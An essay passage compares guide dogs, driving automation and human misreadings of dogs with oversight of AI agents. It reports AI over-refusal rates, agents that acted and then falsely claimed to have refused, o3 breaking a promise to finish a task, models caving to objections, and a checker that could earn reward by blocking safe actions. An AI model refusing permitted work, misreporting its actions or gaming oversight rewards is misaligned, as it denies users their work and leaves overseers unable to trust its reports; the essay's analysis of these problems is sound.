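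De Winter's best argument concerns emergencies. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran simulator tests in which a car had to swerve round a pedestrian. De Winter uses their results to estimate what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. With the automation in full control, there would be 10 collisions, all caused by its errors. With strong shared steering there would be 55, and with weak shared steering 228, because drivers would often prevent the automation from swerving properly. The 99% is an assumption, but the example shows that a person's influence can do harm as well as good. Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the comparison because they act faster than people can. De Winter objects that this conveniently removes the best case for trading control.

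Petermeijer thinks the choice between trading and sharing control depends on the surroundings and on how much warning the driver gets. Trading suits simple, well-structured roads where the car can either alert the driver early to take over or stop safely by itself. Sharing suits messier roads, where nobody knows exactly when the automation will fail. This seems right to me, though it is still mostly a hypothesis. He also notes that a driver can have both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else, so sharing doesn't guarantee attention.

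### Reins for an agent that works for hours

People usually trade control with a language-model agent. Someone asks it to move a company's customer records to a new database, leaves it to work, and comes back to inspect the result. They could share control by editing the same files while it works, but then they would save much less time.

Petermeijer's conditions mostly favour trading control here. A driver may have only a few seconds to take over, but an agent writing software can usually wait for an hour with its files intact, so the person has time to find out what has happened, unlike the drivers in the simulator. The exceptions are actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing every customer, and the agent should stop and ask before taking them.

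The closest thing to rein contact is probably a live record of what the agent does, including the files it changes and the commands it runs. A written progress report is more like a separate signal, which is easier to read but can leave things out, just as a model's reasoning text can omit the hint that determined its answer. Reports are more useful for showing what the agent is about to do, which a record of past actions can't show. If the agent writes "I will delete the old database next," the person has time to object, much as a driver does when the joystick pushes left before the car turns.

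Deciding how often to check an agent's work is like deciding how loosely to hold a horse's reins. Suppose an agent works for eight hours and makes one serious mistake at a random time. Each check takes the person 5 minutes and always catches the mistake if it has already happened. Each hour of work built on the mistake takes 20 minutes to repair. The last column repeats the calculation for four such mistakes.

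| Time between checks | Checking | Expected repairs | Total | Total with four mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 min | 10 min | 50 min | 80 min |
| 2 hours | 20 min | 20 min | 40 min | 100 min |
| 4 hours | 10 min | 40 min | 50 min | 170 min |
| 8 hours | 5 min | 80 min | 85 min | 325 min |

Of these intervals, two hours is best for the more reliable agent and one hour for the other. The less reliable agent makes four times as many mistakes, but the person should check it only twice as often. The numbers are invented, and real checks miss things, but the example gives a reason to adjust an agent's autonomy to its record on similar work instead of choosing once between watching everything and watching nothing.

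Being able to interrupt an agent is useful only if the agent can stop safely. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records between databases may leave some records in both and others in neither. Flemisch and colleagues wanted a vehicle to seek a safe condition, such as stopping, when it had no instructions. For an agent, that might mean finishing or undoing the current batch before handing over control.

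The timing of feedback matters less for an agent doing a task than for a horse, because a person can tell the agent two hours later that its first change was right and its second was wrong. Training a model is more like training a horse. If a grader scores only the finished program, a high score rewards everything the model did on the way, including a shortcut that happened not to matter. Similarly, a rider who releases the reins after the horse has both slowed down and thrown up its head rewards both. Scoring some of the intermediate steps would help if the grader can judge them correctly.

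Instructions can also conflict, as a rider's reins and legs can. Suppose someone tells an agent to make every test pass and never to edit the tests, but one test is wrong. Unlike a horse, the agent can explain the problem, but it may instead choose an instruction to break, much as o3 often broke its promise to a supervisor to finish its task. It is safer to say in advance which instruction takes priority: "Leave the tests alone, even if that means one of them fails, and tell me which."

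When an agent does something strange, the person should also look for causes other than a bad disposition, as Dyson recommends with horses. An agent that keeps rewriting the same file may have contradictory instructions or lack permission to save its changes. To find out, the person can restore the original files and run the task again with one instruction removed, then with the permission fixed. Each version is worth running a few times because agents don't always do the same thing twice.

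## Refusals and warnings, and what they leave unexplained

A blind handler at a kerb says "forward", but the guide dog stands still. The handler has to decide what to do next without knowing what the dog has noticed, and cannot run the crossing again to find out.

Guide dog schools teach intelligent disobedience, the refusal of a command that would cause harm the person has not perceived. The handler benefits from the dog's sight when they most need it, but learns nothing from the refusal beyond "not now".

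### Who judges what at a crossing

The handler chooses the route and the dog keeps the path safe, but both judge the traffic at a road. According to *Seeing Eye Dogs*, a page from the American guide dog school The Seeing Eye, the handler listens to the traffic and says "forward" when it is moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that could still cross their path, such as one turning right on red or running the light, and should stay put until it is safe to go.

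The handler's position matters too. Hwang and colleagues explain that the handler walks beside the dog's hindquarters, so that when the dog halts, the handler can take one more step and still be level with its shoulders. This works because the harness handle is rigid. In *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (Kim, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 18 blind or low-vision people walked with a four-legged robot, first using a rigid handle and then a leash, and 16 preferred the handle. On the leash, people often mistook a sidestep for a turn, because they felt a pull and turned to face it.

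### How dogs learn to refuse

Guide dogs learn to refuse only after they obey reliably, because a handler learns nothing when a dog that often ignores "forward" stands still. Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025) describes the next stage. Trainers set up a hazard, such as a car reversing unexpectedly or a sudden drop in the pavement, and give the command anyway. If the dog stays, they praise and reward it. They then add distractions, noise and faster vehicles. Finally, they teach the new handler not to insist when the dog refuses, which the school calls one of the hardest parts. According to Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience*, trainers twenty or thirty years ago taught the same skill with aversives, meaning unpleasant consequences for going ahead.

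The school describes a handler in Tel Aviv whose dog, Luna, twice refused to cross although the pedestrian light was beeping. Moments later, a motorcycle ran the red light. The story shows what the training is for, but it is only one success, and a school has little reason to publish the occasions when a dog refused and no vehicle came.

A guide dog may also stand still out of routine. Simone, Mondémé and Galatolo (2025), in *Becoming a co-operating pair*, analysed videos of two blind trainees in France getting used to new guide dogs. Guide dogs there stop and sit at every crossing, safe or not, and the trainers told the trainees to stroke and praise them for it. Sitting at the kerb can be a refusal only if the dog stays down after the handler gives the command to cross, and even then the dog may not have heard. In one of the videos, a dog instead began to get up too early, after the trainer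 told the trainee to say "cross" but before she had said it.

### Searching for the reason

Hwang and colleagues interviewed guide dog handlers with a median of 21 years' experience. The handlers repeatedly said that when a dog stopped, they had to work out why. "They can't communicate why, but they just stop," one said. Handlers feel around with a foot or a hand. When they find nothing, some decide to go on, and handlers described tripping off a kerb and falling into a pool as a result.

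One trainer described a former client who died in a subway station. She had heard a train, believed it was hers, and told her dog to board a train that was not there. The trainer did not say whether the dog refused, so the case is not clear evidence that she ignored a warning. Hwang and colleagues include it because better information about the platform might have saved her.

When a dog stops unexpectedly and its handler searches and finds nothing, there may still be danger. Suppose a dog makes 100 such stops. In 60 of them it has stopped for something the handler can find by touch, such as a step. In 15 the danger is out of reach, such as a quiet car. In the other 25 there is no good reason, perhaps just a smell. The handler will find nothing in 40 cases, and 15 of those are dangerous. Finding nothing therefore lowers the chance of danger from 75% to about 38%, which is still far too high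 for stepping into a road. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever a dog can notice dangers that its handler cannot check. If the dog could convey just "step" or "car", the handler would know whether searching by touch could help.

The schools tell handlers to trust the dog, and that must usually be right. But one handler told Hwang and colleagues that her dog balks on New York subway platforms where the stairs come close to the track. She grew up with the subway and sometimes urges the dog on, although her school taught her not to. She may well be right to do so, since there is often no other way along the platform. But the woman who died was also sure of her judgment that the train was hers. The two situations could feel much the same to a handler.

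Handlers and dogs also have to agree on what is worth a stop. One handler wanted her dog to stop only for obstacles at least two inches high, while another, who had been with his dog for two weeks, wanted it to stop at every crack and root. If a dog stops for cracks, most of the things it stops for will be harmless, so its handler has more reason to go on after a quick check. This is one reason trust takes time. Nine days after meeting her seventh guide dog, one handler said she did not yet trust it with her life.

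### When the dog gives no warning

Handlers also draw conclusions when a dog keeps walking, and these can be wrong. All 12 schools in a survey that Hwang and colleagues cite train dogs to avoid or indicate overhead obstacles, but only 2 of the 17 handlers who discussed the subject felt confident of avoiding them. Most described walking into obstacles such as branches, signs, scaffolding or the side mirrors of trucks. Dogs naturally watch the ground, and a branch at a person's head height leaves plenty of room for a dog. One handler's dog similarly ignored the rope barriers in a bank queue because it could go underneath.

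Finding an empty seat is hard for a related reason. Only 7 of 17 handlers were confident that their dogs could do it, and most had sat on somebody. One trainer said that dogs stop for a quiet electric car when it is close or turning, but misjudge one that is far away or coming fast. These counts come from volunteers, mostly older Americans, and they measure confidence, not accidents. They still show that even when a dog is trained to warn about something, its silence doesn't reliably mean the thing is absent.

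On familiar routes, dogs also begin to take over the handler's part of the work. One handler said her dog takes her to her brother's house, four miles away, without further commands after the first crossing. This is convenient unless the handler wants to go somewhere else, because the dog has learned the usual destination and cannot ask whether today's is different. Two other handlers were walking past a grocery store when their dogs turned in, and had to correct them with a firm "No". A trainer said handlers often let such mistakes go because on other days they want the dog to go there.

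### Five steps for a machine that refuses

A machine could ask. It could also work out what the person is trying to achieve and refuse in a way that helps, which dogs seem to do only a little. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) sets out five steps for this, which Mirsky first proposed with Peter Stone for robot guide dogs. For example, a robot's handler on a subway platform might say "forward", believing that her train has arrived.

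1. **Global objectives.** The robot has standing goals that apply whatever the command. Here, the main one is to keep the handler safe.
2. **Local objectives.** It works out what she wants at the moment, which is to board a train.
3. **Plan recognition.** It infers how she means to do it. She expects an open door two steps ahead.
4. **Consistency check.** It compares the plan with both sets of objectives. Two steps ahead there is only the track, so the plan would injure her and would not get her onto a train either.
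5. **Mediation.** It chooses a response, such as asking a question, proposing another plan or refusing. It might stay where it is and say, "There's no train here. The one you heard was on the other platform."

A trained dog can manage a rough version of the first two steps and of the check, at least for the hazards it knows. The dogs that turned in at the grocery store fell short at the third step, and at the fifth a dog can do little except stop or steer around the hazard. Plan recognition also lets a machine object early. In Mirsky's example, a robot could safely take the next turn but predicts that the route leads to a crossing its handler cannot manage, so it suggests another way before they take the turn.

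The third step is also the easiest to get wrong. If the robot misreads the plan, it may confidently refuse a sensible command. The handler on the narrow subway platform would then have to contest the refusal, even though she has used the station all her life.

### The refusal game

Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, reduce the situation to a two-player game. The handler proposes an action, and the dog then obeys or disobeys. If the dog disobeys, nothing changes. The handler knows which actions would reach the goal, but can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones that don't reach it. The dog can tell all three kinds apart. Each cell of the table lists the handler's payoff first and the dog's second.

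| Handler proposes | Dog obeys | Dog disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| An action that reaches the goal | +1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| A harmful action | −1, −1 | 0, +1 |
| Any other action | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

With only one step to play, comparing the dog's payoffs in each row shows that it should disobey harmful actions and obey all others. (One sentence in the paper has the dog disobey the "other" actions too, but the payoffs and the accompanying formula support obeying them.) The handler can predict this, so if an action that reaches the goal is available, she proposes it, the dog obeys, and she gets 1 while the dog gets 0. If no such action is available, she gets 0 whatever she proposes, because the dog will disobey anything harmful. If the dog always obeyed, she would get −1 whenever she happened to pick a harmful action.

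The game already gives the dog an odd incentive, since it gets a point when its handler proposes something dangerous but none when she reaches her destination.

This matters once the game has more than one step. Hornig and Mirsky define a "safety trap" as a set of positions from which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another position in the set. On a station platform with a locked exit, for example, the handler can walk up and down or propose stepping off the edge. If half of her 100 proposals are harmful, the dog earns 50 points for refusing them, while she gets nowhere. The dog would have earned no points if they had got out and gone home.

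The dog can't keep her from a reachable goal that is one step away, because she knows which action reaches it and can keep proposing it, while the dog loses a point for every refusal. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that optimal play reaches the goal whenever it can be reached.

That conclusion looks less secure when the goal is two steps away. Suppose four paths lead from a junction. Three are dangerous, and the fourth leads safely to a corner next to the goal. The handler cannot tell them apart and keeps choosing at random. On average she proposes three dangerous paths before the safe one, so a dog that accepts the safe path when it first comes up can expect 3 points. If the dog refuses it the first time, it loses 1 point but can expect 3 more before the safe path comes up again, for a total of 5. Refusing it twice raises the expected total to 7. The dog gains from refusing the safe path whenever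 more than half of the proposals are dangerous. A real handler would not go on choosing at random, but she cannot tell from the game which refusals were honest.

The remedy is to stop rewarding the dog for each harm it prevents. Suppose it gets 0 for refusing a harmful action, and still loses a point for obeying one or for refusing a safe one. Its best choices in a single step stay the same, but at the junction it now loses a point for refusing the safe path and gains nothing in return. Hornig and Mirsky see a practical advantage in a follower that needs no reward for reaching the goal, since it can attend to safety alone. The changed rewards keep that advantage.

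Guide dog trainers reward correct refusals, but they decide when a hazard appears, so a dog in training has little chance to earn more by refusing to leave. A program that checks an AI agent's actions might have more opportunity to gain rewards this way. If developers trained it to maximise the number of dangerous actions it blocked, it could raise that number by also blocking the agent's safe solution, so that the agent kept trying dangerous ones.

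The game leaves out two things that matter on a real street. Its surroundings never change, so a refused crossing stays dangerous. In real traffic, the car passes and the dog can go. The handler in the game also never mistakes a harmful action for one that reaches the goal, so she is right whenever she insists on reaching it. A real handler can make this mistake, as the woman on the subway platform did when she was sure that the step in front of her led onto her train.

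### What people want a robot to explain

Kim and colleagues tested spoken explanations by having the robot lead people to a restroom and back, talking on one leg of the trip and silent on the other. A researcher controlled the robot behind the scenes. Participants compared the robot with their usual cane or dog on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores meant the robot was better. The silent robot averaged 0.67 and the talking one 1.48.

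All 18 participants rated announcements of obstacles, wet floors and exits 5 out of 5. Directions such as "going forward" averaged 4.6, and one participant called them redundant because he could feel them through the harness. A remark about the weather still got 4.3, which suggests that people were being generous. The differences are small, but they make sense because users can already feel where the robot is going through the handle. Words are most useful for what they can't feel, such as what the obstacle is.

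The participants in *Do Looks Matter?* (2025), another study of robot guide dogs, wanted the robot to override unsafe commands and explain briefly afterwards. A later explanation is fine for a swerve, which is over before anyone could discuss it. After a stop, the handler is deciding whether to insist, so the robot has to give its reason at once, and it should keep it short. One handler interviewed by Hwang and colleagues had tried an electronic aid that gave him so much information that it distracted him from listening to the street. Mirsky cites research in which operators did better when they could ask for explanations as needed than when a system gave them in a fixed order. A robot could therefore give a few words with every refusal and explain more if the handler asks.

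Robots also stop when they can't find a way forward. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind participants used a navigation robot over three weeks, and in the third week it repeatedly failed to get round a slanted wall. Participants had to tell passers-by, played by actors, that they were stuck before anyone moved the robot. Several said they would be uncomfortable asking strangers to move it, especially because it was so heavy. The person holding the handle needs to respond differently to a hole ahead than to a robot that can't get round a wall, but if the robot only stops, they can't tell which has happened.

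### AI models that refuse too little, too much or without a reason

Unlike a dog, an AI agent can say in words that something is wrong, but it does not always do so. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one pair, a user asks an agent to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing on it. In the first version, the records agree. In the second, the file is dated 2024 but the official register gives 2025, so the agent should stop and report the mismatch. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts in the first case and holds back in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

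The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those they should not have done. They were no better at holding back when the task would change something, such as deleting a file, than when it only required a report. Newer models may do better, but skill at tasks did not seem to make models more restrained. Those that could do the first task in a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the second.

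When they should have held back, the agents did the following:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back, and refused or asked a question | 59.9% |
| Held back, but neither refused nor asked | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

The second row is the closest to a guide dog's stop. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the user finds the work unfinished and may tell the agent to carry on, as handlers sometimes do when they find no reason for a stop. The last row has no real counterpart in a dog, because a dog refuses by not moving and so can't refuse after it has crossed the road. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancelled a flight, found no suitable replacement, and only then reported the problem.

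Other models refuse far too readily. *AOR-Bench* (2026) gave models spoken requests that were harmless but could sound harmful, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them. The main cause seems to have been a failure to use background sounds that made the request innocent. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to answer as people from various social groups. When the task was to judge whether a text was offensive, false refusal rates ranged from 0% to 87% depending on the model. Because refusal rates differ so much, a user who changes models has to learn again what a refusal means, much as a handler does with a new dog.

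Many refusals also come without a reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Most of the newer models usually gave one. In 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request before the model could reply, and the user got only an error message.

Giving reasons for a refusal may help the model as well as the user. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared ways of training models to turn down harmful requests. Models trained on examples that gave only the reason for refusing, without a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that", refused fewer harmless requests. This is probably because a reason has to fit what the person asked, whereas a stock phrase fits any request with an alarming word in it.

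It is less clear that users will appreciate refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated a series of AI responses to factual questions. They were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. Wrong answers fell in between, even though people recognised that they were less accurate. Giving a reason for refusing raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Refusing some questions also did not lead people to consider a model's other answers more accurate.

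The only reasons given in that experiment were that the model had found too little or conflicting information, which gave people nothing to check. Writers interviewed for *Beyond Compliance* (2026) wanted a reasonable explanation and suggestions for what to do instead. An agent moving customer records might say, "I haven't deleted the old database because 312 customers in it are missing from the new one. Shall I copy them first?" The user can count the records herself and decide what to do next.

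A reason like this also partly avoids the problem that models misreport their own reasoning, because the user needs to know only whether the records are missing, not whether their absence really stopped the agent.

### Declining and taking over

People have good grounds to worry about a machine that is allowed to disobey. Mirsky discusses HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that overrides its crew and endangers them. She also warns that if a system can set aside instructions, someone may trick it into setting aside its safeguards. When a machine overrules a person and causes harm, it is hard to say who is responsible. According to Hwang and colleagues, guide dog handlers readily blame themselves for accidents because they know what to expect of their dogs, but people may not know what to expect of a machine.

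The best reply is that refusing to act gives a machine much less power than taking over. Mirsky puts the two at different levels of autonomy. A dog that won't step into the road is at level 2, and a dog that pulls its handler away from an obstacle is briefly in control, at level 3. A person whose agent refuses to send an email can still send it herself, but she can't easily undo the damage if the agent has changed her password to stop her. However, the levels don't reliably reflect this difference. One of Mirsky's examples at level 1, the lowest at which an agent has any autonomy, is a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has rejected the correction, which is a small takeover that a lawyer might find more alarming than a refusal.

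Refusal is safe only when standing still is safe, as it is in the game, where disobeying always leaves the players where they were. A guide robot that stops halfway across a road because it mistakes a shadow for a hole puts its handler in danger. An agent can also do harm by stopping halfway through moving a company's records. In such cases the machine should object before it starts, if it can.

A person also needs some way to overrule a mistaken refusal. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that every refusal should come with a justification, and they list which refusals a user may override. Users could accept a risk to themselves but could not force a machine to endanger bystanders, who have not agreed to the risk. This would let the New Yorker continue along her platform, but it would also have let the other woman step off hers.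 Slavkovik and colleagues seem undecided about such cases, because they write elsewhere that a user should have no choice when the machine would directly cause them serious harm by obeying.

They would also let users override refusals made on legal or ethical grounds if the users understand the violation and accept liability for it. One of their examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails. The recipients, like the bystanders, have not agreed to the risk, so by the same reasoning the user should not be able to force the assistant to send the emails.

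## How people misread animals and AI systems

A handler who urges a guide dog on after it has refused to cross may have misjudged the street, or she may have mistaken the dog's warning for stubbornness. Pet owners often guess whether a dog is happy, frightened or sorry, and they rarely find out whether they were right.

These mistakes can have different causes. Someone may go by the situation and hardly look at the dog. Someone else may look closely but read the dog's expression as if it were a human's. And people who know a dog well may trust their reading of it more than they should.

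### Judging a dog by its surroundings

In *Barking up the wrong tree* (2025), Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne of Arizona State University tested how much people rely on the situation when they judge a dog's emotions. Molinaro filmed her father with the family dog, Oliver, a 14-year-old pointer-beagle mix. In some clips her father did something Oliver was likely to enjoy, such as showing him a toy or his lead. In others he gently scolded the dog, or brought out a vacuum cleaner or a cat. Molinaro then made copies of the clips that showed only Oliver, on a black background.

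According to Science News' *You might be reading your dog's moods wrong*, 400 students rated how a dog named Oliver felt. They rated him as happier in pleasant situations than in the others when they could see the setting, but their average ratings were the same for both kinds of situation when they could see only the dog.

Another 513 students watched clips that combined Oliver's reaction to one thing with footage of another. In one clip, he seemed to be looking at a toy but had really been looking at the vacuum cleaner. South Seattle Emerald's *Dogs are 'Man's Best Friend,' but Can We Ever Truly Know How They Feel?* (2025) explains that other clips, used for comparison, swapped one pleasant setting for another or one unpleasant setting for another. The students' ratings depended on the setting, whatever Oliver was doing. Yet Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals*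 reports that most of the students believed they had judged by the dog's behaviour.

Wynne told the New York Times that people seem to have "a big blind spot around the dog himself". Zsófia Virányi, who studies dog cognition in Vienna, objects that an experiment with one dog can show only how people read that dog in those situations. She adds that floppy-eared dogs like Oliver are much harder to read than dogs with pointed, mobile ears.

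The situations were also mild, because the researchers did not want to frighten Oliver. If he looked much the same when he saw the toy and the vacuum cleaner, the students had few cues to notice. Researchers could test this by asking experienced dog trainers to sort the clips with the black background. If the trainers could do it, the students were overlooking something.

Relying on the setting can also be sensible. Suppose nine out of ten dogs are happy to be shown a toy, and a stiff posture is twice as common in unhappy dogs as in happy ones. If a viewer sees a stiff dog being shown a toy, the toy alone makes the odds 9 to 1 that the dog is happy, and the posture halves them to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. Even a careful viewer should therefore call the dog happy, and would be wrong only because an editor had added the toy.

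The students' clearer mistake was thinking that they had based their judgements on the dog itself. An owner who makes the same mistake may see their dog limp slightly on its favourite walk, assume it is enjoying itself as usual, and feel sure that they have checked how it is doing.

### Whether the viewer's mood matters

People might also project their own mood onto a dog. Molinaro and Wynne (2025) tested this in *Paw-spective shift*. Students first looked at seven photographs meant to put them in a good, bad or neutral mood. They then watched nine clips of three dogs on a black background, with each dog shown once in a pleasant situation, once in an unpleasant one and once at rest. One dog, for example, saw a toy in the pleasant clip and a vacuum cleaner in the unpleasant one.

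In the first experiment, 291 students in three groups saw photographs of people, faces, landscapes and objects. The photographs strongly affected the students' mood, accounting for 76% of the variation in how they said they felt, but the three groups then rated the dogs similarly.

In the second experiment, with 296 other students, the photographs showed dogs. They affected mood about as strongly as those in the first experiment. This time the ratings changed too, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted. Students who had seen cheerful pictures gave the dogs sadder ratings than students who had seen upsetting pictures. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings.

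Mood probably wasn't the cause, since the unrelated photographs changed it just as much. Perhaps a resting dog looks glum to someone who has just seen several delighted ones, which would fit the finding that the effect was clearest for clips of dogs at rest. The effect appeared in Canyon's clips but not in Henry's or Oliver's. Canyon always came first, so the comparison may have worn off, or something about Canyon may have produced the effect. Molinaro and Wynne considered several explanations from research on human faces and found none that fully fitted.

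The contrast between the two experiments is also less certain than it looks. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, and a reviewer quoted in PeerJ's *Review History* wondered whether it was too small to detect a weaker one. If the unrelated photographs had an effect as small as the dog photographs did, an experiment of this size would miss it about a quarter of the time. Faunalytics reports that in the earlier study of Oliver, people in a better mood rated him as happier. The evidence about mood is therefore much less consistent than the evidence about the setting.

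### Judging an AI's answer by how it is presented

People often can't tell from a language model's answer whether it is right, and have to go by the explanation that comes with it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from several models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, measured from the probabilities the models gave to their answers.

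People who read the AI models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the models were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Those models are now old and today's make fewer mistakes, so the overestimate may have shrunk. But the effect of length comes from how people read, so better models would not necessarily remove it.

Steyvers and colleagues also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a separate problem from overconfidence. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 answers right, and a user thinks each one is 80% likely to be right. Lowering every estimate to 60% would correct her overconfidence, but she still wouldn't know which 40 answers were wrong. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, people improved on both measures.

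People do respond to such wording. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. A doubtful tone is therefore useful only if the model uses it when it is more likely to be wrong. If it hedges everything, or at random, users will learn to ignore the hedges or will distrust correct answers.

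People therefore seem to make the same error with AI as with animals, reading the situation, although the presentation of the answer misleads them instead of a vacuum cleaner. Removing the misleading cue may help in both cases. A programmer whose agent says it has fixed a bug could look at the changed code and run the program before reading the agent's summary. She would then form her own judgment of the work before a long, fluent account could influence it.

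### The guilty look

Many owners say their dog looks guilty after doing something wrong, even before they discover what it did. The dog may lower its head, look away or slink off, as an embarrassed person might. Owners often conclude that it knows it has broken a rule.

*Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced by the dogs' action* (Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton, 2015) describes a 2009 experiment in which Alexandra Horowitz tested the guilty look. Owners told their dogs not to take a piece of food and left the room. Either the dog then ate the food or the experimenter removed it. When the owners came back, some scolded their dogs and others greeted them warmly. The scolded dogs looked guiltier, whether or not they had eaten the food. The look was strongest in dogs that were scolded without having eaten it, perhaps because they did not expect the scolding.

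Horowitz concluded that the guilty look is a fearful response to scolding. Owners, however, claim to see it before they know about any misdeed. In a later experiment by Hecht, Miklósi and Gácsi, owners guessed better than chance whether their dogs had eaten forbidden food. But they had already seen how their dogs behaved in an earlier round, so they may have based their guesses on the dogs' habits. Hecht explains that owners could not tell when they relied only on the dog's behaviour.

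Ostojić and colleagues ran a stricter test with 96 owners in Croatia. The experimenter decided whether the dog got to eat the food and whether there was food there when the owner returned. The owner watched the dog for ten seconds without speaking to or touching it, then said whether it had eaten the food.

| | Food visible when the owner returned | No food visible |
|---|---|---|
| Dog had eaten it: owners who said so | 15 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
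| Dog had not eaten it: owners who said it had | 11 of 24 | 15 of 24 |

Owners accused 26 of the 48 dogs that had eaten the food and 26 of the 48 that had not, so they were right half the time. Because they were judging their own dogs, this result also weakens the case that owners would do much better than the students who watched Oliver.

The experimenter's presence may have affected the result. A dog might forget a rule, or think it no longer applies, when its owner leaves and someone else takes over. Ostojić and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the test with a machine removing the food instead of a person. Even so, an owner who takes a scolded dog's cringing as a confession is mistaken, because scolding makes innocent dogs cringe too.

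Language models can similarly appear to admit mistakes they haven't made. When users objected to correct answers, the models Yao and colleagues studied often apologised and changed them.

The causes differ, since the dog is probably afraid of its owner, while training has made the model more likely to give way. But the same test works for both. A user can object to several answers she knows are right. If the model apologises for those too, she should give its apologies little weight and ask it to show where the error is.

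### When bared teeth look like a smile

Young children make a more dangerous version of this mistake. *Can Children of Different Ages Recognize Dog Communication Signals in Different Situations?* points out that they may think a dog showing its teeth is smiling, when it may be about to bite.

Törnqvist, Höller and colleagues (2023), in *Matters of development and experience*, showed pictures of human and dog faces to 28 four-year-olds, 31 six-year-olds and 34 adults. The four-year-olds recognised 86% of the angry people, but only 30% of the aggressive dogs if they had lived with a dog and 44% if they hadn't. They clearly understood anger, so their difficulty was with how it looks on a dog. Adults recognised about 90% of the aggressive dogs, but they answered on a different scale from the children, so the exact size of the gap between adults and children is uncertain.

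Meints, Brelsford and De Keuster (2018), in *Teaching Children and Parents to Understand Dog Signaling*, showed six-second videos of dogs to 124 children aged three to five and 40 parents. Three-year-olds misjudged 53% of the dogs that were growling, snapping or otherwise threatening, and in 65% of those errors they called the dog happy. A common comment about a stiff, staring dog was "It's looking at me – it likes me!"

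Everyone then watched a few minutes of training videos, in which a narrator described what the dog was doing, explained how it felt and said what to do. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after. The parents took their second test the same day.

| Dog's behaviour | Age 5, before | Age 5, a year later | Parents, before | Parents, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening, such as growling or snapping | 64% | 81% | 83% | 100% |
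| Avoiding, such as walking away or crouching | 27% | 20% | 52% | 93% |
| Early signs of stress, such as licking its nose or yawning | 20% | 13% | 28% | 73% |

Children who began the training at four recognised 76% of threats a year later, compared with 64% for five-year-olds who had not yet had it, so the training probably helped beyond the improvement that comes with age. It had no lasting effect on their understanding of subtler behaviour, and a child who recognises only the growl misses the chance to back off earlier.

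The parents' results for subtle behaviour are harder to interpret. Before the training, they correctly rated only 28% of the dogs that were licking their noses, yawning and so on. But a yawning dog may just be tired, and a six-second clip leaves out what happened before it. The training taught people to link a yawn with worry, and the test counted that answer as correct. To use this knowledge at home, a parent also has to notice whether the dog yawns after a long walk or while a child is hugging it.

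### Reading a model's reasoning as a person's

A model's reasoning text also looks human. It contains phrases such as "wait, let me check that", which in a person's notes would mark where they found a mistake. Readers naturally assume that the steps that would matter in a person's reasoning also mattered in the model's.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this assumption in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They measured which earlier steps in a reasoning text influenced a later one by checking how the later step changed when the text was different. They then asked people to pick the influential step from four options. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

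On the questions where most people agreed with one another, the majority was right only 42% of the time. People who guess at random don't usually agree, so guessing alone probably doesn't explain a score that close to chance. The participants seem to have shared an idea of how the reasoning worked, and it was wrong more often than right. This would be expected if they were reading the text as they would a person's, although it doesn't prove that this was the reason.

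The finding is separate from the question of whether reasoning text is faithful. Even if the text included every step that influenced the answer, a reader might still misidentify those steps. Reasoning text is still useful, because a reader can check whether a calculation is correct, or notice that a model has written down a plan to cheat, without knowing which sentence caused which. But it is risky to infer that a total must be reliable because the model double-checked it, and the reader would do better to add it up herself.

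### What experience improves

People can sometimes read dogs correctly. *The Science and Social Validity of Companion Animal Welfare* describes an experiment by Bloom and colleagues in which people looked at photographs of three breeds of dog in situations meant to make the dogs happy, sad, angry, afraid or disgusted. People identified the emotions significantly more often than chance. They did worst with the Rhodesian Ridgeback, the only one of the three breeds with floppy ears, which supports Virányi's point about Oliver.

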